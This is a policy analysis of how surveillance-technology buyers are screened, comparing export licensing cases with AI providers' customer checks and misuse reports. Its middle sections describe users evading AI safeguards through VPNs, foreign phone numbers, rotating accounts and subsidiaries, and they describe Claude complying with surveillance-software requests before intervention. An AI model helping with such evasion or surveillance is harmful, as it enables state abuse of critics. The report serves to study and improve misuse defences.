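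BAFA also lists any state customer with security duties as a red flag. Nearly every buyer of spyware or interception equipment fits that description, so this flag does little to help a vendor tell them apart. Evidence that a customer has already misused a similar product is much more informative. When a company finds a red flag, BAFA expects it to investigate further but not to abandon the deal, and it describes the whole duty as one of effort rather than result.

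The EU could also warn exporters by publishing a list of risky surveillance items and destinations. But for each entry, all 27 member states must confirm that they would require a licence for essentially the same transaction, and BAFA notes that silence does not count as agreement. A single government could therefore keep its own vendor's best customer off the list. Hughes Hubbard's *EU Commission Publishes New Guidelines on Scope of Catch-All Controls* points out that the guidelines also don't tell an exporter that finds a problem what to include in a notification or when to send it.

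These tests of awareness matter little for the most notorious products, such as systems for delivering spyware and equipment for intercepting phone calls. These are on the EU control list, so the exporter needs a licence regardless of what it knows about the buyer. The authority then decides whether to grant the licence, and the exporter's main duty is to give the authority truthful information.

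### Blue Coat and the false destinations

Blue Coat Systems, a California company, made devices that monitor and filter internet traffic. Between about October 2010 and May 2011, its distributor in Dubai, Computerlinks FZCO, sold $1.4 million worth of them to the Syrian government in three transactions. Computerlinks told Blue Coat that the devices were going to Iraq and Afghanistan, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Dubai firm fined $2.8 million for shipping Blue Coat monitoring gear*. For one order, Computerlinks named an Afghan internet provider, Liwalnet, as the customer.

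The real buyer was the state-run Syrian Telecommunications Establishment, which controlled the country's internet access, according to Privacy International's *US government cracks down on surveillance technology reseller*. Computerlinks also helped the buyer monitor individual users' online activity and stop them from getting around censorship. It gave some of this help in April 2011, a few weeks after mass protests began in Syria.

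On 25 April 2013, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2013) announced that Computerlinks had agreed to pay $2.8 million, the statutory maximum, and submit to independent audits. Export Law Blog read the charging documents as evidence of a systematic effort to lie to Blue Coat.

Aramex Emirates, a freight firm that forwarded some of the devices from the United Arab Emirates to Syria in two shipments, had less excuse. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that a company circular had told staff in October 2009 not to send American products to Syria. Its recipients included employees who worked on these shipments, but nobody applied the rule.

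EFF (2013), an American digital rights group, concluded that vendors have to identify the final purchaser even when they sell through several middlemen. Blue Coat could have checked with little effort by asking Liwalnet to confirm its order, using contact details that did not come from Computerlinks. A determined distributor might have arranged for someone at the Afghan company to falsely confirm the order, but it would then have needed an accomplice as well as a false form.

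Identity checks are good at preventing this kind of failure, because the lie was about a fact that somebody could have verified at the time.

### What Hacking Team and the Italian authorities knew

The Italian spyware company Hacking Team had a published policy of reviewing its buyers, and it usually knew who they were. There were also public warnings about some of them. In 2012, security researchers found that the United Arab Emirates had used its software, along with FinFisher, against the activist Ahmed Mansoor. In 2014, Human Rights Watch documented that the Ethiopian government had used both companies' products against journalists and opposition members abroad.

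In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's internal files, including a 2012 contract worth €960,000 with Sudan's intelligence service. The company had told UN investigators who asked about Sudan that it had no current business there. An internal customer list marked the country as "not officially supported". The files also showed that Hacking Team continued to serve Ethiopia after the 2014 findings.

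The leaked emails recorded a rare case of an authority trying to stop sales on human rights grounds. In late 2014, Italy's economic development ministry halted Hacking Team's exports because customers might use them for internal repression. The company complained to contacts elsewhere in the government, and the ministry lifted the halt within weeks. In 2016, when the customer list had been public for months, the ministry withdrew the company's general licence to sell outside the EU.

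A better questionnaire would have achieved very little here, because the ministry had identified the correct risk before the leak and then gave way under pressure. In its dealings with Ethiopia, the vendor had detailed published evidence of abuse and kept looking for reasons to continue. This resembles the wilful blindness that the American definition and BAFA's leaflet both try to prevent. Its dealings with Sudan were worse, because it knew who had signed the contract.

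### NSO's vetting and Israel's licences

NSO Group's customers had to pass two sets of checks, the company's own and those of Israel's defence ministry. NSO cites the business it gave up as evidence that its checks work. In its 2021 report, NSO said that, besides the $300 million in rejected sales, it had disconnected five customers since 2016 after investigating misuse, losing more than $100 million in revenue. In its report for 2022 and 2023, it said it had suspended or terminated six customers, losing $57 million.

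Those figures come from NSO, which did not name the customers. If they are right, NSO was willing to lose real money over misuse. But every customer it disconnected had first passed its vetting. The terminations are therefore evidence that NSO sometimes responded to abuse, and also that its checks before the sale did not reliably predict abuse.

According to Human Rights Watch, Rwandan authorities have used Pegasus against journalists and dissidents since at least 2017. Researchers found "substantial" evidence that Azerbaijan was also a customer and had hacked journalists, activists, academics and a UN worker in Armenia. Both governments were already notorious for persecuting their critics, so the danger should have been clear without an investigation.

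Mexico was harder to judge in advance. It had elected governments and clearly needed to investigate violent drug cartels, so a licensing official could reasonably have believed that its agencies would use Pegasus for that purpose. Some of them may well have done so while others spied on journalists. An end-user statement from such a government can be accurate when an official signs it and still be of little use two years later.

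In November 2021 the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that the defence ministry had cut the number of countries eligible to buy Israeli cyber products from 102 to 37, dropping Mexico, Morocco, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, among others. The Pegasus Project had brought worldwide publicity and the United States had just sanctioned NSO, but these countries' human rights records had not suddenly changed that year. The ministry could have drawn up a shorter list years earlier from much the same information.

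A list of eligible countries is crude because it excludes a well-supervised police unit in a country with a bad government and does nothing to stop sales to an abusive agency in an approved one. But it is hard to manipulate, because a buyer can hide its intentions much more easily than its nationality. For governments like those of Rwanda and Azerbaijan, such a list would probably have prevented more harm than carefully reviewing each application.

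### The licences that Human Rights Watch found

Human Rights Watch looked for evidence of such sales in official records. It filed freedom of information requests with the export authorities of all 27 EU countries and with the European Commission for the surveillance licensing data that countries report to the Commission each year. It published the results in May 2026.

The seven countries that supplied data were Bulgaria, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Poland and Sweden. Eight authorities, including two regional ones in Belgium, replied that they had reported no such exports in the last five years. Twelve requests ended in a refusal or, in France's case, no answer. Germany, Greece, Italy and Spain, which are among Europe's largest exporters of these items, refused. The Netherlands also refused, although the Dutch ministry publishes a version of the data on its website.

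The Commission also refused, partly on the ground that countries had sent it the data through an encrypted system. When the Netherlands and Slovenia asked the Commission how to handle the requests they had received, it supplied wording for a refusal, which both countries copied almost exactly.

The Bulgarian data confirmed surveillance exports to Azerbaijan and 20 other countries between 2020 and 2023. In 2022, at least one company in Bulgaria exported intrusion software, phone interception systems or both to Azerbaijan. By then, researchers had documented how Azerbaijani authorities used such tools against journalists and civil society. Bulgaria's economy minister said the ministry had a policy of "zero tolerance for abuses" but would not discuss the exports, citing commercial secrecy.

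Circles, a company affiliated with NSO, has a licence to export from Bulgaria. It reportedly sells a system that exploits weaknesses in the international phone network to track people and intercept their calls. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that Circles supplied Azerbaijan, and the data don't include company names, so without further evidence this is only a coincidence.

Poland licensed phone interception systems for Rwanda in 2023. The Polish ministry told Human Rights Watch that several agencies assess the human rights risk of each export and that in this case "no such risk was identified". That conclusion is remarkable because a 2013 Rwandan law had given the authorities wide powers to intercept communications with little legal oversight, and the government's use of Pegasus against dissidents was public knowledge. The buyer may have been an agency with a clean record, or Polish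 officials may have had reassuring information they could not share, but the ministry gave neither explanation.

EU law allows officials to complete every required step and still approve a sale that a stricter rule would have forbidden. Under the EU's common rules on arms exports, member states must refuse a licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the item for internal repression. The Dual-use Regulation only requires them to consider those rules, among other factors. According to SIPRI, the official guide to the common rules deals with military equipment and does not explain how to assess whether a country has used surveillance tools properly.

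Greece is a clearer example of approval despite the risk. On 15 November 2021, about two months after the new regulation took effect, Greece gave the spyware company Intellexa two export licences. CDT Europe quotes the European Parliament's committee of inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware, which found that the Greek government had admitted licensing sales of Intellexa's Predator to repressive governments such as Madagascar's and Sudan's. Sudan's army had seized power three weeks before Greece issued the licences.

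### Why the data cannot settle more

Human Rights Watch could identify these sales only because of chance details in the spreadsheets. Poland's spreadsheet listed applications for only one type of technology and no refusals, so every destination on it must have received that type. Bulgaria's gave destinations for approved exports, while the standard form gives them only for applications. If Poland had also reported one application for forensic tools, or one refusal, nobody outside the government could have worked out what went to Rwanda.

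The regulation requires the Commission's annual report to cover the number of applications "by item, the issuing Member State and the destinations concerned", as well as the decisions. Human Rights Watch reads this as a requirement to present the details together. But in January 2024 the Commission issued guidelines telling countries to report items and destinations separately, and it publishes the decisions only as a total for the whole EU. If a country licensed spyware for Uganda and a phone-extraction tool for Norway, it would report the two products on one sheet and the two destinations on another, so a reader could not tell which government had received the spyware.

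The Commission defends the separation by arguing that few companies export these items, so combined figures could expose their business. That is a real concern in a country with a single spyware vendor. However, the regulation requires numbers, not the names of companies or products, and it already requires countries to consider commercial secrecy before submitting their data. Markéta Gregorová, who led the European Parliament's work on the law, told fellow members in 2021 that its transparency rules would help journalists and campaigners identify problematic companies, but the present forms make that very difficult.

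The forms also collect the value of refused applications but not of approved ones. The public can therefore learn how much European companies lost because of the controls, but not how much they earned from selling to governments that abuse surveillance.

Even complete licensing data would leave large gaps. A licence for Rwanda does not identify the agency that received the equipment and cannot show whether anyone used it against a journalist. The figures also omit products that an authority considers exempt, such as the Swedish phone-extraction tools. Since most of the largest exporters refused to answer, Bulgaria and Poland may look worse than their neighbours mainly because they were more open. The study shows that EU countries approved exports to governments with well-known records of abuse, but not how often those exports led to further abuse or how often officials refused licences.

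### Which failures better screening could have prevented

The table sorts the cases by what went wrong, though some involved more than one failure. The last column is a judgement about checks that were practical at the time.

| Failure | Example | Could better screening have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | Computerlinks told Blue Coat its devices were going to Iraq and Afghanistan | Probably, if Blue Coat had contacted the named buyers |
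| Resale through another country | Aramex forwarded the devices from the United Arab Emirates to Syria | Yes, if staff had applied the company's own rule |
| Wilful blindness | Hacking Team kept serving Ethiopia after reports of abuse | Not by the vendor alone, since it already had the evidence |
| A real customer that later abuses the tool | Mexico and Pegasus | Only partly before the sale; monitoring afterwards would have helped more |
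| Approval despite the risk | Poland's licence for Rwanda; Greece's licences for Predator | Only with a rule that required refusal |

Identity checks would have helped mainly with the cases in the first two rows. They are also the easiest checks to improve, which may explain why proposals for customer screening concentrate on them. But when the Ethiopian, Rwandan and Sudanese governments bought surveillance technology, the seller or the authority knew who the customer was and went ahead.

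Stronger knowledge standards could have helped with the third row, since a vendor that must treat a high probability of abuse as knowledge has less room to wait for proof. They would not have changed the Polish or Greek decisions, because phone interception systems and spyware already needed a licence, and the officials who granted it had access to the same press coverage as everyone else.

Examples of screening that worked are harder to find. Italy's halt on Hacking Team's exports lasted only weeks. Human Rights Watch reads the Swedish data as confirming that Sweden refused or prohibited surveillance exports in 2022 and 2023, but the spreadsheets do not identify the buyers, and the one for 2023 lists no applications. The sales NSO rejected may include some to governments that would have hacked journalists, but nobody outside the company can check. No source names a government that was turned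 away by a vendor or an authority and then went without the tool.

That absence is weak evidence that screening never works. A successful refusal leaves no infected phone for researchers to examine, and neither the vendor nor the authority has much reason to publicise it. Some abusive governments may not even apply because they expect to be refused. The known cases therefore make screening look less effective than it is, though nobody can estimate by how much from the present data. If the Commission published refusals by item and destination, researchers could at least check whether the governments that Europe refused later obtained the same kind of tool elsewhere.

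## What an AI company can know about its users

Licensing officials often knew who the buyer was and approved the sale anyway. An AI provider tends to know less about who its customers are. It can read their requests, sometimes over months, but may have only an email address and a payment card to identify them.

### What each signal reveals

| Signal | What it can reveal | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
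| Account details, such as email and phone number | Links to other accounts or to known abusers | New accounts and foreign phone numbers |
| Payment | A name, a bank and a billing country | Resellers, stolen credentials, or a contractor who pays with a personal card |
| Location, from the internet address | The country the user connects from | A virtual private network (VPN), which routes traffic through another country |
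| Ownership | The company or government behind a business customer | Subsidiaries abroad and personal accounts |
| Content over time | The purpose of the work | Dividing the work among accounts or into harmless-looking tasks |

Most of the published evidence on these signals comes from providers' own reports about users they caught. Those reports omit users who hid successfully, so they probably make the signals look better than they are.

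Account details can help a company identify its users. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI connected a group of Chinese-language accounts to known hackers partly because someone had registered with an email address that had reportedly also sent phishing messages. But users can easily open new accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one person in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 Claude accounts to mass-produce fake news for an opposition party's supporters, so losing any one account would have been only a minor setback.

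Payment details can identify the wrong person. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an API key and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An API key is a code that lets software use a model at the account holder's expense, so the billing records would have identified the victim of the theft.

A user's location is weak evidence of their purpose. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, so people working for Iranian state propaganda institutions used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to register. An Iranian dissident who wanted to use Claude would have to do the same. A VPN can still help investigators link accounts. Anthropic found the same commercial VPN exit point in two related cases of Chinese police surveillance, although the VPN's other customers presumably share it.

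### What users disclosed in conversation

The content of users' conversations has revealed the most about them, partly because users are careless. The Iranian propagandists who had disguised their location repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institution they worked for. In a Chinese operation that compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and other religious leaders, one user mentioned being an information security officer for the state.

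OpenAI also identified its October 2025 cases from users' requests. One user, possibly connecting from China through a VPN, asked for help with a social media "probe", purportedly for a government client. The probe would scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for what the user called extremist speech, and for ethnic, religious and political content. A second user, probably connected to a government entity, was writing a proposal for a system to warn of travel by Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from western China. The system would compare transport bookings with police records and flag people classed as "Uyghur-related" and high-risk.

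Neither user asked ChatGPT to monitor anyone. The first wanted project plans and sales material, and the second wanted only a general proposal, not help building the system. OpenAI could not confirm that any Chinese government entity had used either tool, and it thought the activity looked like individuals using ChatGPT rather than an institution adopting it. These cases are good evidence of what people hoped to sell or propose to Chinese officials, but not that ChatGPT tracked Uyghurs.

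They also show that a provider can learn about a surveillance project very early, because somebody usually has to write the proposal before anyone builds the system. But writing proposals is ordinary office work. OpenAI puts such requests in a "gray zone", along with requests to translate texts or modify code, and its investigators look for patterns in a user's behaviour instead of judging single requests.

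A case from Mali shows why the longer record matters. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant in the capital, used Claude to build the state intelligence service a surveillance platform covering about 25 million SIM cards. An identity check might have found only a software consultant. But the subscriber asked Claude to remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number, which is hard to explain innocently. According to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that individual government employees and contractors increasingly automate work that once took teams of analysts. A security service's activity may therefore appear as heavy use by one subscriber.

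A company may have evidence of misuse and still fail to act on it in time. Claude refused explicit profiling requests from two Iranian surveillance units, but Anthropic admits that its safeguards did not block many of their requests for surveillance software. In one of the Chinese police cases, Claude complied across many sessions before anyone intervened. Anthropic did better with a commercial vendor profiling social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. It banned the account in June 2026, during the pilot stage, and found no evidence that the later stages of the vendor's system had reached real targets.

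### Who is paying for an influence operation

Influence operations are harder to trace because the account holder may be working for someone else. In 2025 Anthropic banned an operator who ran over a hundred social media bot accounts to promote several clients' political narratives. Claude wrote posts and decided when the bots should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts had instructions to reply with humour or sarcasm if someone accused them of being bots, according to Candid.Technology. At least four campaigns used the network. They resembled state-sponsored work, but Anthropic did not establish a link to any government.

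OpenAI later connected this operation to an actor it had banned from ChatGPT in 2024, which neither company could have done from its own logs alone. Sharing information also helped in Kenya, where a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to someone producing political posts in batches of fifty and making them look like spontaneous public opinion.

In its 2026 report, Anthropic traced a larger commercial service to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The agency ran about 70 fake news websites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X, and published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It sometimes rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. Shared hosting connected the sites to a single Claude account, but Anthropic could not confirm who had commissioned the articles. A check on the customer would have shown that it was a real advertising agency in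 a democracy.

The cases in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) left similar gaps in what the company knew. In June, OpenAI described a group of accounts, probably from China, that posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. It concluded that the users probably worked on a social media team at a private Chinese company serving provincial governments. They were easier to identify because they had uploaded a report on their objectives, including how to set up accounts that platforms would not detect. Most of the posts got little or no response.

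OpenAI needs data centres, so it has a commercial interest in how Americans see them, and its account of this campaign deserves some caution. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint about electricity prices, so the campaign was deceptive only about who was making it.

Another group in the same report used vocabulary typical of China's public security system, but OpenAI could not tell which institution they belonged to. The users also asked ChatGPT for a concept for monitoring online opinion. It gave general advice on storing and managing data but no ideas for collecting it.

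Anthropic's access sometimes lets it detect a campaign while the operators are still planning it, which is an advantage over social media companies. But it cannot follow the campaign once the content leaves its service, so it depends on researchers and other companies to learn what happened next. Outsiders may also notice a campaign first. Anthropic found a Russian operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from investigators who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation.

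### What journalists found on Microsoft's cloud

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call jointly reported that Unit 8200, which intercepts communications for Israeli military intelligence, was storing huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. Microsoft ordered an outside review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

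Microsoft knew who this customer was, but its monitoring did not reveal how the customer was using its technology. In May 2025, after an earlier review, Microsoft had said it found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Smith explained that the later review relied on Microsoft's own business records because the company does not read customers' stored content. He acknowledged that the Guardian's sources had information Microsoft could not access.

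An AI provider that processes conversations on its own servers can usually learn more than this. But some business customers negotiate contracts under which the provider does not keep their conversations, and others run models in a cloud environment that the developer cannot inspect. These arrangements protect hospitals and law firms from leaks, though the provider may then have to rely on the customer's description of its work, as export officials do. Large government agencies are among the customers most likely to want such terms.

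### Bans by region and ownership

The bluntest form of screening excludes whole countries, whatever the user's purpose. Anthropic already barred customers in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, but companies from barred regions kept using Claude through subsidiaries elsewhere, according to its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025). RTÉ reported that in September 2025 Anthropic extended the ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from those regions. An executive estimated the lost revenue at "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

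The change addresses the weakness that the Atlantic Council identified in country-based controls, since a Singapore subsidiary wholly owned by a Chinese company no longer qualifies. A buyer can still avoid the ban by holding only 49% or by using an employee's personal account. The ban also treats a Chinese toy company's subsidiary the same as a police contractor's, but does not cover the French advertising agency. Ownership is a poor test of whether someone plans to spy on critics, though it is a reasonable one for the concern Anthropic gives as its reason, that Beijing could compel a company to share data or help its intelligence services.

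### Verified access for sensitive work

OpenAI and Anthropic have public verified access schemes for fields such as cybersecurity, but not for surveillance work. The nearest equivalents are OpenAI's approval for police and intelligence uses and Anthropic's negotiated government contracts. Neither company publishes clear criteria for these.

Copying the cybersecurity schemes would not be enough. An identity card can prove that someone is a police officer, but the people who abused surveillance in these cases were often real officials. To approve a search of phone records, a provider would need to see a warrant, check that the court was genuine, and limit the work to the people and dates the warrant covers. It would also need some way to judge whether the court was independent. Journalists and human rights investigators, meanwhile, may have good reasons for tracing people but no warrant and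 sometimes no employer.

### Customer checks for rented computing power

A provider's checks are mostly voluntary, but the US government now requires some for computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It narrows the Bureau's earlier position that cloud access was not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It also closes much of a gap that had let companies that could not import chips without a licence rent them in foreign data centres. An earlier rule, in January, had already made customer checks against unauthorised remote access a condition of certain licences to send chips to China, according to the Federal Register (2026).

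Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Chip exporters, foreign chip factories and data centres must check their customers, including whether anyone owns or controls them indirectly.

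According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the size of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 chip rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Operators cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across linked data centres. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on such a customer after the chips arrive, and data centres that already serve one have 90 days to get a licence.

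These checks are much stricter than anything most AI users face, but they would rarely catch a surveillance project. An interior ministry could run face recognition on a few dozen chips, and the rule doesn't cover a ministry in a country without a US arms embargo, however many chips it rents. The Bureau's stated concerns are mainly military and intelligence threats to the United States. They include "weaponized disinformation" aimed at American interests, but not a government's treatment of its own critics.

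### Why most flags can be wrong

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a provider runs an automatic filter over its 10 million accounts to find the 1,000 that are abusive. The filter catches 90% of the abusive accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

It correctly flags 900 accounts, but it also flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,000, which is 9,999 innocent accounts. About 8% of the 10,899 flags are therefore correct. Abuse is so rare that even a tiny error rate among ordinary users produces far more flags than the abusers do.

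If the provider banned every flagged account automatically, it would therefore ban about eleven innocent users for each abuser. A filter for surveillance would probably flag journalists who investigate spyware and exiles who ask how the police might track them more often than other innocent users, because their questions use the same words as an abuser's. For even half the flags to be right, the filter could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 innocent accounts.

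Human review makes the same filter much more useful. At 20 minutes per account, checking all the flags would take about 3,600 hours, roughly a year's work for two people, which a large provider can easily afford. If the reviewers ban 95% of the abusive accounts they see and mistakenly ban 2% of the innocent ones, they will make 855 correct bans and about 200 mistaken ones.

A provider could also run the filter only on groups of accounts where abuse is more common. Suppose 50,000 accounts regularly work on monitoring software and 500 of them are abusive. With the same error rates, 90% of the flags would be right before human review. But legitimate work in this group looks much more like abuse, so the filter would probably make more mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the innocent accounts, most of its flags would be wrong again.

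| Method | Abusive accounts found | Innocent accounts affected | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter on all accounts | 900 | 9,999 | 8% |
| Filter on all accounts, then human review | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| Filter on monitoring-software accounts, 0.1% false alarms | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| Filter on monitoring-software accounts, 2% false alarms | 450 | 990 | 31% |

Review would require employees to read the conversations of about 10,000 people who had done nothing wrong. For an exiled activist, that would be an intrusion and could lead to a leak. A provider can reduce the risk by showing reviewers only the flagged passages at first, but they may then miss abuse that is only apparent from a pattern over months.

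The filter also misses 100 abusive accounts, and human review of the flagged accounts cannot find them. If the most skilled operators are the best at avoiding detection, those 100 could do more damage than most of those the filter catches, so tips from researchers and other companies would still matter.

How a provider should respond to an automatic flag depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Blocking a single answer wastes a few minutes of an innocent user's time, so a provider can reasonably do that on fairly weak evidence. Closing an account can cut off someone's work, so a person should make that decision after reading enough of the record to understand what the user was doing. The record may still not show whether a police officer has a warrant or a reporter has an assignment, so the reviewer should usually ask the user before closing the account.

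## Whether penalties changed the behaviour of surveillance vendors

Closing an account is usually the harshest penalty an AI provider imposes on an abusive customer. States can go further against a surveillance vendor by prosecuting its managers, cutting it off from suppliers and freezing its money, and the vendor's victims can sue it. Most of these penalties came years after the abuse, and some vendors changed owners but did not visibly change how they chose customers. Penalties seem most likely to have worked on Sandvine, a network equipment company that says it has left dozens of undemocratic countries since the United States penalised it.

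### Criminal cases in Germany, France and Greece

In May 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of FinFisher, the spyware company behind the sales to Bahrain, under Germany's foreign trade law with selling its product to Turkey's intelligence service without an export licence. The contract, worth about €5 million, dated from January 2015, more than eight years before the charges. Journalists and human rights groups had filed a criminal complaint in 2019, and police had searched the company's premises in October 2020. FinFisher filed for insolvency in early 2022, before the managers were charged.

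The investigation probably hurt FinFisher more than a conviction would have, since the company collapsed before any court had ruled on the sale. The collapse ended its spyware sales, but its former staff could still use their expertise elsewhere.

The French cases have taken even longer. Amesys, a French technology company, supplied Muammar Gaddafi's Libya with an internet monitoring system under a 2007 contract. Human rights groups filed a complaint in 2011, and in June 2021 investigating judges charged executives with complicity in torture. The business had passed to a related company, Nexa, which sold a similar system to Egypt in 2014, when French judges were already investigating the Libyan sale for complicity in torture. The judges charged Nexa executives in 2021 too, but an appeals court reportedly annulled the charges over Egypt. The Libyan investigation evidently did not deter the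 people running the business from selling to another repressive government.

The Greek proceedings concern Intellexa's Predator spyware. The affair became public in 2022, when a financial journalist and the leader of a centre-left party said they had been targets, according to The Straits Times' *Greek wiretapping victims sue spyware firm Intellexa for damages* (2026). The head of the state intelligence service lost his job over it. In February 2026 an Athens court convicted four people, including Intellexa's founder, Tal Dilian, of misdemeanours involving the secrecy of communications. The court suspended their prison sentences pending appeal.

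The convictions came about five years after the hacking, which was unusually quick, but the court convicted private individuals and no officials. Prosecutors had shelved the part of the case that might have established who ordered the surveillance. *Predator Spyware Case Reopening Sought After Founder's Israeli Court Admission* (Carassava, 2026) reported that the victims' lawyer, Zacharias Kesses, asked prosecutors in July 2026 to reopen that part because Dilian had admitted in an Israeli court filing that he sold Predator to Greek authorities. The same month, eight victims sued Intellexa and people they believe are connected with it for €1 million each.

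The journalist Thanasis Koukakis has taken his case to the European Court of Human Rights. Greek intelligence had monitored him, and someone had separately infected his phone with Predator, according to Dnews' *Greek Predator Spyware Case Moves to European Human-Rights Court* (2026). In November, Kesses was still complaining of gaps in the prosecutors' investigation and of political pressure in favour of the people convicted, in an interview reported in Dnews' *Ζαχαρίας Κεσσές «NB Daily»: «Μην κάνεις μήνυση και εδώ είμαστε»* (2026). He represents the victims and is not neutral, but Dilian's own filing also makes it harder to treat the affair as the work of a rogue company.

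### The American measures against NSO, Candiru and Intellexa

The United States can act faster because putting a foreign company on the Entity List does not require a trial. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024), officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that a company has acted or might act against US national security or foreign policy interests. A committee drawn from several departments adds companies by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

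In November 2021, four months after the Pegasus Project revelations, the Bureau listed NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company. It found that both had supplied spyware to governments, which used it against officials, journalists, activists and others. The Bureau would then normally refuse American suppliers a licence to sell controlled goods or technology to either company.

The listing hurt NSO, which had borrowed heavily and became less likely to repay its lenders. It dismissed about 100 employees in 2022, and its chief executive stepped down. Ownership passed from the lenders to one of NSO's founders in 2023, and then to American investors led by the film producer Robert Simonds in October 2025. The new owners appointed David Friedman, a former US ambassador to Israel, as executive chairman.

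None of this is good evidence that NSO now treats potential targets better. By its own account, the company was already turning down customers before it was blacklisted, and its newest report no longer gives the figures. *WhatsApp Discovers NSO Group-Linked Spearphishing Attempts* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that NSO was still on the blacklist in June 2026. American ownership may improve its chances of getting off the list and winning American business, but it does not protect journalists whose governments already have Pegasus.

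The United States put Intellexa and its affiliate Cytrox on the Entity List in July 2023. In March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Dilian, his associate Sara Hamou and five companies, and it added five more people and another company that September. These sanctions freeze any assets held in the United States by those named and forbid Americans to deal with them. Foreign banks often refuse sanctioned customers too, because the banks need access to the American financial system.

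Intellexa nevertheless stayed in business. Google's security researchers reported in December 2025 that it was still supplying spyware to governments. At the end of that month, the Treasury lifted the sanctions on Hamou and two other people. A US official said they had taken steps to separate themselves from Intellexa. Lifting sanctions on people who do this could be sensible, since it gives employees and business partners a reason to leave an abusive vendor. But the Treasury published so little about what the three had done that outsiders cannot tell whether the sanctions changed their conduct or whether good lawyers got the sanctions lifted.

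### Sandvine's listing and its promises

Sandvine made equipment for deep packet inspection. Internet providers mostly used it to manage traffic, but governments could also use it to block websites or interfere with a particular person's connection. In 2018 Citizen Lab traced website blocking in Egypt and spyware delivery in Turkey to the company's devices. In September 2023 it reported that someone had used a Sandvine device to try to install Predator spyware on the phone of Ahmed Eltantawy, an Egyptian politician planning to run for president.

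The United States put Sandvine on the Entity List five months later because, according to the Federal Register (2024), the company had supplied deep packet inspection technology to the Egyptian government, which used it for mass web monitoring and censorship. The legal basis was the same as for NSO.

The effects on Sandvine were severe. It could not get essential American components, and it had a stock of equipment in the United States that it could neither export nor install, according to people familiar with the company cited in *Human rights risks amplify financial fallout for surveillance tech firm Sandvine* (Gallagher, 2024). Some American customers would no longer talk to it. The companies that cut ties included Microsoft, Zoom and Salesforce, according to *Sandvine removed from U.S. blacklist after supplying tech for mass surveillance* (McIntyre, 2024). By August Sandvine had carried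 out mass layoffs, and Francisco Partners, the American private equity firm that bought it in 2017, no longer owned it.

The new owners were American investment firms that had lent Sandvine money, according to Sandvine's *New ownership group commits new financing* (2024). They were likely to lose much of that money if the company stayed on the list, so they had a strong reason to give the US government what it wanted.

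In September 2024 the company published its promises in a statement that AppLogic Networks, as Sandvine is now called, still has on its website:

- It would leave every country that the Economist Intelligence Unit's 2023 Democracy Index classed as non-democratic. It said it had already left 32 countries and would leave another 24.
- It would stop serving the Egyptian government by 31 March 2025, and its other Egyptian customers and the remaining countries by the end of that year.
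- It would give 1% of its profits to organisations that protect digital rights.
- A new ethics committee would examine relevant business decisions, and a human rights adviser would report to the board.
- It would find a new chief executive and take a new name.

In the statement, Sandvine also admitted that customers had misused its products and that its earlier responses had been insufficient. Spyware vendors usually admit much less.

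The Bureau removed Sandvine from the list on 21 October 2024, less than eight months after adding it. A State Department official said the case proved that tools like the list "work in driving reform". That claim was premature, because by its own count Sandvine had left 32 of the 56 countries it planned to leave, and it had not left Egypt, the country that had led to the listing. The government therefore gave up its main leverage over the company while Sandvine still had customers in the Egyptian state.

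Access Now's *Proceed with caution* (2024) made a similar objection at the time. The group welcomed the reforms but argued that officials should not remove a company from the list because of promises in a press release. It wanted published criteria for removal and a probation period with public reports, after which officials could list the company again if it had not kept its promises. The Commerce and State Departments promised to monitor Sandvine closely but did not commit to publishing their findings.

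Sandvine still needed protection from its creditors, which it obtained on 7 November, 17 days after leaving the list. The countries it had left or was leaving had brought in about 45% of its 2023 revenue (Kovacevic, 2024, *Sandvine Corporation et al., CCAA*). It expected total revenue to fall by half and still owed $431.8 million in secured debt (McIntyre, 2024, *Sandvine files for bankruptcy protection after U.S. blacklist sinks revenue*). The commitment to leave was probably serious, because a company that only wanted better publicity would be unlikely to give up so much business.

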